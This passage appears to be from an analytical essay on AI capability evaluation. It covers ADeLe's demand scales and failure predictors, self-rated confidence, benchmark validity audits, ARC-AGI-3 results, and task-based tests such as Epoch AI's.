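The comparison between the first and third assessors is not quite fair, because GPT-4o rated the items and is a much stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Some of the demand levels' advantage could therefore come from GPT-4o's better understanding of the questions.

In a fairer comparison reported in the supplement, a Llama model of the same size and generation as the fine-tuned Llama annotated the demand levels. The forest's AUROC was then 0.803 on known tasks, 0.764 on new tasks and 0.714 on new benchmarks, against 0.840, 0.788 and 0.692 for the fine-tuned Llama. The demand levels thus improved the ranking only on new benchmarks, the hardest test, though the forest remained better calibrated on all three.

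However, the forest does not depend on having GPT-4o as the annotator. With DeepSeek-V3 instead, its AUROCs were 0.835, 0.809 and 0.739, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Evaluators will usually want a model to rate the items, and they can use any strong one.

### Which ratings the forecasts depend on

Three of the 19 ratings (atypicality, volume and unguessability) have little to do with ability. A random forest that used only these could predict many failures, because models do worse on unusual, long or open-ended questions. The supplement reports several tests in which the researchers removed or replaced ratings.

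| What the predictor used | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Removing atypicality, volume and unguessability lowers predictive performance by only 0.012 on known and new tasks and 0.016 on new benchmarks. Using only these three lowers it by 0.10 to 0.11 in each test. The 16 ratings for cognitive abilities and knowledge therefore contain nearly all the useful information. But on known tasks, the other three alone still provide about 70% of the full forest's advantage over guessing. This is possible because atypicality and volume tend to rise with the other demands.

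The researchers see the success of those three ratings as a warning about benchmarks. If a model's score depends heavily on the number of answer options or the length of the questions, the benchmark is a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test.

Forecasts for new benchmarks are almost as good with the six most useful ratings as with all 19. The six include unguessability, logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, and the scale for knowing what one knows. The researchers chose them after seeing which ratings mattered most across all their forests, which makes the comparison slightly too favourable to the short list. Because the most useful ratings also differ between families of models, the researchers advise against dropping scales based on one set of benchmarks. This advice is sensible, but it leaves many individual scales with little support from the forecasts. The scale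 for understanding other minds, for example, was the least useful, perhaps because it had too few items.

### One difficulty rating against nineteen

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the case for many scales. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and gave the forest only this number. The ADeLe Team argue that one-number measures, including METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have limited predictive power. The single difficulty rating does perform much worse than the 19 ratings on known tasks, by 0.11, but the gap shrinks to 0.05 on new benchmarks.

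For the two largest DeepSeek models, the single rating predicted success on new benchmarks slightly better than all 19 ratings together, with AUROCs of 0.703 and 0.710 compared with 0.691 and 0.703. Across all 15 models, it also matched the fine-tuned Llama. Much of the forest's predictive ability on new benchmarks therefore probably comes from general question difficulty.

(The supplement's captions for these results seem to swap "task" and "benchmark". The ADeLe figures that they quote for comparison, 0.811 and 0.747, make the right order clear.)

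Other ways of classifying questions predicted success less well. Predictions based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals from remembering facts to evaluating arguments, had an AUROC of 0.58 on new benchmarks. Those based on a taxonomy of six common uses of language models, such as summarising, had 0.56. Adding the difficulty rating raised both to about 0.71. These results support the researchers' choice of scales over the two taxonomies, which were not designed to list the abilities that questions require.

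### Forecasts from the ability profile

None of the results so far used an ability profile. The ADeLe Team describe their forecasts as a match between a model's profile and an item's demands, but the forests received only the demands as input and learned from each model's past successes and failures. The supplement confirms this, since it suggests combining ability levels with demands as an alternative to the separate assessors they built.

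The forests are still indirect evidence for the profiles. A forest can forecast o1's results only if o1's success depends on the demands in some regular way, and the ability profile summarizes the same dependence. But the profile's 18 numbers may leave out much of what a forest learns, such as which combinations of demands lead to failure.

The preprint illustrates a forecast from a profile with a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. An item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 should defeat it, because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. The supplement turns this reasoning into a formula:

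S = [(Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r), with the sum running over the 18 scales.

S is the predicted chance of success, aᵢ is the system's ability on scale i, dᵢ is the item's demand on that scale, and g is the chance of a lucky guess. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the usual ability curve with a steepness of 1, so the chance is 95% if ability is three levels above the demand and 5% if it is three levels below. The formula takes the ordinary average of the 19 chances when r = 1, and lower values of r give more weight to the smallest chances.

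The researchers tried three values of r, and 0.25 gave the best ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.757. The forest's AUROC is about 0.84 on known tasks, so replacing it with the profile lowers the AUROC by about 0.08. It also raises the calibration error about tenfold, from 0.011 to 0.106. The profile still ranks items better than the single difficulty rating does on known tasks, even though the formula needs no training beyond estimating the abilities.

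Much of the calibration error comes from how the formula combines the chances, so it is not good evidence against the ability estimates. Suppose a system faces an open-ended question, where g is 0, and all its abilities are three levels above the demands. With r = 0.25, the formula gives it a 77% chance of success. If one ability is instead three levels below the demand, the forecast falls only to 68%, because the other 17 abilities keep it high. A system that lacks a necessary ability should nearly always fail. The formula also gives at most an 81% chance on such a question, however far every ability exceeds the demands, because the zero for guessing is always one of the 19 chances it combines.

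Multiplying the chances, as measurement layouts do for abilities that are all necessary, would treat a missing ability more sensibly. But with 18 scales, the result would be far too low for a system with ample ability on every scale, because eighteen chances of 95% multiply to about 40%. An evaluator would also have to change the curves, perhaps by using the steepness that ADeLe already estimates for each one.

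The supplement gives one set of results for the formula, with no separate figures for new tasks or new benchmarks. The abilities also come from the same battery as the items. The 0.757 therefore shows how well a profile summarises known results, but is little evidence of how well it predicts results on unseen tasks. A direct test would estimate the abilities from 19 benchmarks, forecast the results on the twentieth, and compare the forecasts with those from the forest and the single difficulty rating.

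Other methods have come closer to testing whether inferred abilities predict success on unseen tasks. Burden and colleagues predicted results in the Animal-AI Olympics directly from inferred abilities, but only for held-out items of familiar kinds. Kearns predicted scores on held-out tasks from abilities estimated across many models. Both used narrower ability profiles than ADeLe's.

### Predicting a score from a description

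An evaluator who only wants to forecast results may not need to infer abilities. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o would get on a benchmark, using a written description that left out the benchmark's name and questions. The descriptions covered the task, the data source, the scoring rule and how the tested model was prompted. The 2,290 cases came from published papers.

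On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average. Always predicting the average score gave an error of 21 points for papers from 2023 and 2024 and 23 points for those from 2025. GPT-5 did about as well on the 2025 papers, which appeared after its training data ended, as on the earlier ones, so it was probably not just recalling published scores.

An error of 15 points is too large for most decisions about using a model, since the forecast for a true score of 75 could easily be 60. GPT-5 was better at telling which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, especially when the scores were far apart. Park and colleagues propose using such forecasts to decide which benchmarks are worth building, not to replace testing.

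Seven PhD students who made 20 predictions each from the same descriptions were off by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points for the average. Nicholas Carlini found that people did only slightly better than chance when they predicted which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. Outperforming human intuition is therefore weak evidence that any of these methods predicts well.

The 15 points cannot be compared directly with ADeLe's calibration error of 0.04. Suppose an assessor gives every item in two equally large benchmarks a 70% chance, and the model solves 90% of one and 50% of the other. If the evaluator pools the items, the calibration error is zero, even though the forecast for each benchmark is off by 20 points. Park and colleagues' measure would count both errors in full. However, the evidence for their method is narrower because they predicted scores for only two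 models, both of which had already been the subject of many publications. A predictor would have less published research to use for a newly released model.

### Models that rate their own chances

Another approach is to ask the model being tested for its own assessment. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks. Some of the models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, were newer than those in the ADeLe study. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things from 1 to 10, including how much effort the task took and its own ability to do it.

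Confidence ratings were usually too high, and other ratings often predicted failure better. Effort ratings were the most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings were more useful for recall tasks. Compared with confidence alone, the best rating raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on model type and task difficulty. Some of this gain comes from selecting the best of the seven ratings for each model. But effort also added information when the researchers combined it with confidence in a statistical model, and that gain does not depend on selecting the best rating.

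These ratings are much easier to obtain than an ability profile because they require no item scales or record of past results. Their main drawback as forecasts is that the model gives them after attempting the item, so they can help a user decide whether to trust an answer but not whether to give the model the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also collected ratings before the attempt, and report that assessing effort and ability beforehand made the model's signals more reliable for deciding which questions it should answer.

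A model's rating of its own "ability" is another output that may or may not correlate with success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether it reflects real self-knowledge. The rating also doesn't show why the model would fail, whereas a demand profile might show that the item requires graduate-level chemistry.

External assessors have sometimes predicted models' performance better than the models themselves. According to the supplement, Schellaert and colleagues predicted models' results on more than 100 BIG-bench tasks more accurately than the models' own confidence did. In another study, a small language model trained as an assessor identified nearly half of a larger model's failures without access to the larger model. Such assessors can learn a model's weaknesses from its past results, but they generally do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of task.

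These methods use different models, items and measures, so their results do not show which is best. PredictaBoard, a framework that Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2025, offers a common test. It evaluates a language model together with an assessor, which predicts whether the model will succeed on each item, because users benefit from both high performance and predictable failures. Suppose one model solves 84% of a company's items, but nobody can tell which it will fail. Another solves only 78%, but an assessor flags 20 items in every 100, and 18 of those are failures. If staff handle the flagged items, the second model gets 76 of the remaining 80 right, or 95%. The company should probably choose the second model, even though its average is lower. The ADeLe paper mentions PredictaBoard as a way to compare assessors, possibly including its own.

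### Reusing the demand scales

Other researchers have begun to use the ADeLe ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) trains assessors on the demand levels to predict the risk of failure before a model answers, and also uses the levels to examine when different signs of reliability work. Its ratings come from the original ADeLe battery, so the paper extends the method more than it tests it on new tasks.

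*Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to rate a benchmark's items by their cognitive demands, then picks a small subset that preserves their variety, so that an evaluator can run the subset instead of the whole benchmark. Some earlier methods chose items with item response theory, which requires results from other models, whereas demand ratings require only the items themselves. But a good subset only estimates the score on the benchmark it came from, which is much easier than forecasting results on a new one.

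ADeLe's main prediction results come from the researchers who designed its scales. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first release. The sharp drop for reasoning models on new benchmarks makes it risky to assume that the 0.75 average would hold for current systems, most of which reason in a similar way.

Extending these predictions to agents is a bigger step. According to the preprint, few of its benchmarks test agent-like functions, such as interacting with a changing environment or adapting decisions along the way. An annotator can rate a question's demands from its text, but the demands of a long software project depend partly on what the agent does. A poor design choice in the first hour may lead to a much harder debugging problem in the fifth, and a rating of the original instructions would not include that added difficulty.

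## How far current evaluation practice falls short

Few published evaluations include a prediction. Most report only a score on a set of items, even when the benchmark is named after an ability. An ability-oriented design needs a defined ability, fresh items of known difficulty, an estimate that holds when the items change, and a tested prediction.

Some programmes do describe AI systems by their abilities. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out nine scales for policy makers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a score for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes ranking AI systems against a sample of adults on ten mental faculties. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar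 games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a system learns.

| Practice | Defined ability | Fresh items | Known difficulty | Estimate survives a change of items | Tested prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical public benchmark | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| OECD indicators | Yes | No | Partly | Untested | No |
| Hendrycks's AGI score | Yes | Partly | No | Untested | No |
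| DeepMind's framework | Yes | Planned | Planned | Untested | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Untested | No |
| ADeLe | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

ADeLe does best on difficulty and prediction, but its items come from public benchmarks, so models may have seen them in training. Its atypicality scale partly allows for this. Its forecasts on new benchmarks came from assessors trained on each model's results, and its designers have not published a comparable test of the ability profiles.

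According to Freiesleben, AI researchers who want to test a complex capability such as reasoning typically start by writing the benchmark, before working out what the capability includes. Psychologists consider this bad practice because the test will probably leave out parts of the capability. AI researchers also often choose data because it is available. Freiesleben adds that the only conditions of validity they know well are statistical ones, such as drawing items independently from the same source. A benchmark can meet these conditions without measuring the capability it is named after.

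### What 14 benchmarks claim and what they require

The ADeLe Team tried to measure how often this happens. For 14 of the benchmarks in their battery, they translated the stated aims into their own scales and checked whether the items made varied demands on those scales. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the largest overlap between claimed and measured abilities, at 40%. Omni-Math had 33%, ChemLLMBench had 25%, and MMLU-Pro and the mathematics part of LiveBench each had 17%. The other nine had 0%, including the reading and reasoning questions of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

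In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a benchmark is sensitive to a scale if its items have an average demand of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. The percentages match a simple ratio:

overlap = scales both claimed and measured ÷ scales claimed, measured or both.

The team lists five claimed scales for SciBench. The items pass on two of these, applied sciences and natural sciences, and on no others, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%. Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems, passes on two of its four claimed scales. It also passes on two that its designers did not claim, attention and identifying relevant information, so its overlap is 2/6, or 33%.

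The list omits the battery's other six benchmarks because they don't pass on any scale. The same ratio would also give them 0%, bringing the number of benchmarks at 0% to 15 out of 20.

These figures depend heavily on how the team translated the claims. SciBench's stated aim is scientific problem-solving, and the team took this to include the social sciences, although its problems come from physics, chemistry and mathematics. Without the social sciences scale, the overlap would be 2/4, or 50%. Three of the benchmarks at 0% test reasoning about when events happened. ADeLe has no scale for this, so the team counted it as quantitative and logical reasoning.

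Whether a benchmark passes also depends on how widely its items are spread across levels. A benchmark with equal numbers of items at levels 2, 3 and 4 of logical reasoning has a standard deviation of 0.82 and fails, while one with equal numbers at levels 1 to 4 has a standard deviation of 1.12 and passes. A benchmark whose items all required level 4 would also fail, although a model that solved most of them would have shown strong logical reasoning. The team have good reason to require a spread, since items at one level cannot show how far above or below that level a model is. But a benchmark with a narrow range still measures something, so the team's label for such cases, "claimed, not measured", is misleading.

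In other cases the ratio is too lenient. Suppose every item in a mathematics benchmark requires level 4 reading comprehension. The standard deviation for reading is zero, so reading does not count as measured and does not lower the overlap, even though a poor reader would fail every item. A separate rule in the paper would catch this by requiring an average demand below 2 on every scale the designers did not claim. No benchmark in the audit did well on both rules.

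Some verdicts are also borderline. MedCalcBench contains medical calculations, but the paper concludes that it really tests whether a model can scan the information it receives. Its average demand for attention is 2.0, exactly the threshold, and GPT-4o's ratings are typically accurate only to within about one level. With a slightly lower average, MedCalcBench would not have passed on any scale.

The percentages are therefore poor measures of how bad each benchmark is. The audit's more general point, that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its items require, has better support. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model solved 61.8% of the easier olympiad problems in OlymMATH and 59.1% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers often use to test reasoning. The scores are similar even though, according to the ratings, GPQA requires less reasoning and much more knowledge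 of science than the olympiad problems.

### Experts, percentages and percentiles

The OECD chose to assess AI by ability because lists of tasks had become unwieldy. Labour economists had moved from asking which occupations AI would affect to asking which tasks it would affect. But a modern economy has thousands of tasks, and most require several skills at once. The OECD's scales cover nine broad areas, such as language, social interaction and creativity, with five levels for each. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

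A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to develop the scales. They used formal tests where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, especially for the upper levels. Each ability has a written definition that others can dispute, but there is no rule for turning results into a level. Another group of experts could therefore choose a different level based on the same evidence. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

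The OECD's ratings describe the state of the art rather than any particular system. A language model may provide the evidence for one scale and a robot for another, and no single machine need have all the rated abilities. An education ministry can use the ratings to think about what schools should teach, but a company cannot use them to choose between two models. The OECD finalised the published ratings in November 2024, so they are a poor guide to current AI. It planned a first update for early 2026 and work on new tests from 2027. The ADeLe Team prefer ratings based on models' actual results, but accept that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement theirs.

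Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score individual models on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Like any average, the total can hide large differences between abilities. A model could reach 57% by doing moderately well on everything, or by getting full marks on five abilities and almost nothing on the rest. The ten separate scores are more useful, and show that both models had almost no ability to store new long-term memories. But these scores come from collections of tests without a common scale of difficulty, so they can change when the tests change. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to check results on reworded or similar questions. This would expose memorised answers, but it wouldn't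 reveal whether a model had practised that type of question.

One of the ten abilities is speed, which Hernández-Orallo does not regard as an ability. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed out of their list of faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they recommend measuring it separately. They write that existing AGI benchmarks, including the one that uses these ten abilities, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

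As a plan, the framework by Ryan Burnell and his colleagues is the most careful of the three. Burnell also led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 language models, but here the team chose the abilities in advance instead of inferring them from test scores. Eight of the ten abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Each ability is defined by what a system can do, not how it does it.

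The plan is to test each faculty with several kinds of task, keep the items private, and have an independent party check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The evaluator would then report the share of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty, with a margin of error.

A system's percentile among adults would not change when a developer released a new model, but it could still change with the test items. If half of the adults get all 20 items right on an easy reasoning test, a system that makes one careless mistake falls into the bottom half. On a hard test, the same system might outperform 99% of the same adults. Burnell and colleagues recommend including items with a wide range of difficulty, and suggest that item response theory might give more robust scores than adding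 up results. Either would help, but Burnell and colleagues have not yet shown how stable the percentiles would be.

Percentiles are also hard to use for prediction. If a system outperforms 80% of adults at reasoning, an evaluator who wants to predict its result on a new item needs to know how adults near that level do on that item. The evaluator must then assume that people and machines find the same items hard, which is not true of some simple spatial problems.

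The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests do not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks in other areas are public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data science site Kaggle to build the missing evaluations. The framework's designers expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, for example, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links between the faculties and real-world performance.

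### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, starts from a different idea of ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence if a developer can buy the skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some details, each task in the chosen range contributes

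value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covers. If two systems reach the same skill on a task that is equally new to both, but one needed 3 units of priors and experience and the other 12, the first gets four times as much credit. A chess program with a large library of stored games may therefore get little credit for playing well.

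This matches Hernández-Orallo's distinction between a skill and the ability to acquire it. It also deals with the Perl program that passed IQ tests, because the program's rules for each question type would count as priors. But Chollet measures priors and experience by program length, as the complexity measures behind the C-test do, and nobody can calculate these quantities for a modern language model. Its developers would first have to disclose the training data, and someone would then have to decide how much of it was relevant.

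ARC-AGI-3 approximates the definition. The player enters a game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so a system loses points if it finds the solution only after a long trial-and-error search. The games rely on basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, rather than language or school subjects. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of the games private.

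These choices satisfy the requirement for fresh items better than most benchmarks do. The human baseline provides some information about each level before a system tries it, but it is not a rule for predicting how hard a new game will be for AI. The score covers only what happens during the game. Two systems may need the same number of actions even though one of them practised on thousands of similar games in training. Chollet's formula would give the practised system less credit.

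Progress on the test was very fast. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the environments when it launched in March 2026, and the leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. It quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficient action on 96% of the levels, and that it had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments and more efficient at learning to solve them.

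In November 2026, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%. It did so in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a standard-setup score of 79% for Astra's main rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. How GPT-6.2 Astra compares with its rival therefore depends on the software around it.

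MindStudio, a software company, suggests in its analysis of the earlier GPT-6 Astra result that the adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If so, the standard setup discards that reasoning, like taking away a person's notes after every move in a puzzle. The adapted score would then be a fair measure of OpenAI's products, provided they keep reasoning between steps too. MindStudio objects to OpenAI's launch chart because the chart compares this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

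Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, questions about historical events no longer test a system's memory if it can search the internet.

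Under Chollet's definition, the contents of the added software matter. A general method of keeping notes could help with any long task. Software that listed common game rules would add priors, so the system should get less credit for the same score. A headline score of 100% doesn't show which kind of software was used, so an evaluator who publishes one should also describe the setup.

Researchers have also not yet shown what else scores on the test predict. If it measures efficient learning, systems that do well on it should need less practice than others on quite different new tasks, which researchers could check. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team itself warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

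### What developers mean by "capability"

Developers mostly use "capability" to mean performance. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as having state-of-the-art capabilities in areas such as using computers, software engineering and cybersecurity, and supports this with benchmark scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI notes that the model's results on ExploitBench and another test, ARC-AGI-3, are as high as those tests can measure, so they don't show the limit of what the model can do. This is a serious gap in cybersecurity, where the most dangerous tasks may be harder than any in the test.

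Many papers show "capabilities" as a radar chart, with one axis for each area. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that the values are often average scores by benchmark or subject. A model that scores 70% on logic benchmarks and 50% on metacognition benchmarks looks stronger in logic, but the logic questions may have been easier. The paper argues that a score counts as a capability only if the evaluation takes into account the difficulty or demands of the items.

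System cards sometimes include ability estimates. For example, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reports Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this estimate is population-dependent and uses a single number to cover all abilities.

Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say when a model needs stronger safeguards, use the word "capability" in yet another way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns "High" capability to a model that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability to one that could open up new ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Both companies set separate levels for areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

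The ADeLe researchers complain that the levels in safety evaluations "were never defined or scaled". "Never defined" is too harsh on these two frameworks, which define the levels by what someone could do with the model, a sensible basis for deciding on safeguards. The complaint about scaling is largely right. Neither definition specifies what share of which items a model must solve to reach the level, or how a result on one test should change the forecast for another. Staff and outside experts have to judge whether success at a simulated break-in means that the model could help with a real one.

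A developer who concludes that a model is below a dangerous level is claiming that it lacks an ability. Harding and Sharadin's account implies that a model that fails with the prompts and tools evaluators tried may still succeed with others. The 30-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups shows how much the choice of setup can affect results.

### Testing the job itself

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by testing a system on the work it is supposed to do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judges their output by the standard it expects of people. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

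In November, Hong reported results for their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two have nearly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the standard for employees, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The near-tie on the index is compatible with the 17-point gap because similar overall scores can reflect different strengths. The tasks also differ from benchmark questions. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones rather than compare models with people, and often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

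However, the 17-point gap may not apply to a software firm's own work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks made with 14 specialised data companies. They chose 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch AI's tasks favour Fable 5.2, but both results can be correct for the work they cover.

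Kan and colleagues also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at software engineering, even though it ranked first. Lee's separate figures for software engineering had already pointed to this weakness in the model's predecessor, so even a rough profile can give useful warning of a weakness that an overall score hides.

Epoch AI's test is also a good argument for task-oriented evaluation. The organisation could judge the work by whether it would accept such work from an employee, without deciding whether planning a research project requires metacognition or how many levels metacognition has. A mistaken theory of abilities therefore could not distort the result, just as it could not distort the postal service's count of misread postcodes.

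Direct tests also give results that are easier to interpret, although Hong and colleagues say that their evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks. A manager can understand "below the standard we expect of staff" without learning what an ability of 4.3 means. Direct tests can even help explain failures, because a person who reads the output can notice what went wrong without a theory of abilities. In research tasks, for example, Hong and colleagues found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

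Task-oriented testing is enough for many decisions, even when the system is general-purpose. A firm that wants a language model for three jobs can test it on those three jobs. If the model succeeds on 80% of 200 randomly chosen cases, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. No ability-based method has been shown to reliably predict a model's score on a new benchmark that precisely. Burnell and colleagues, whose own framework is ability-oriented, call it absolutely critical to test a system on the important work it will do.

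The defence is much weaker for the company that develops the model, because it has no representative sample of what users will ask next year. It can add more tasks to its tests, but the results from Epoch AI and GDPx rank the same models differently, even though both were serious attempts to cover valuable work. An ability estimate would help if it predicted results on work that neither test includes.

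Evaluators also need new direct tests for every new use. Ability estimates, like direct tests, need new results for each new model, but evaluators can collect these automatically and, if the forecasts hold up, apply them to many uses. Epoch AI published a second round of hand-graded results within about a month because both leading companies had released new versions. A small firm with dozens of uses could not afford to grade results by hand for each use whenever a new version came out.

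An average score from a direct test also does not show which outputs to check. A firm could train an assessor on its own past cases to identify them, without estimating any abilities, but the assessor would probably do worse on new kinds of cases.

Rare and dangerous uses are the hardest to test directly. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station to see whether it would succeed, so they have to infer the answer from simulations and other tasks. Rare failures are hard to measure because detecting them takes many cases. If a model makes no serious error in 200 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is far too high for a system that handles a million requests a day. Ability estimates have not solved this problem, because their curves are least reliable where success is almost certain and the remaining failures come from occasional slips.
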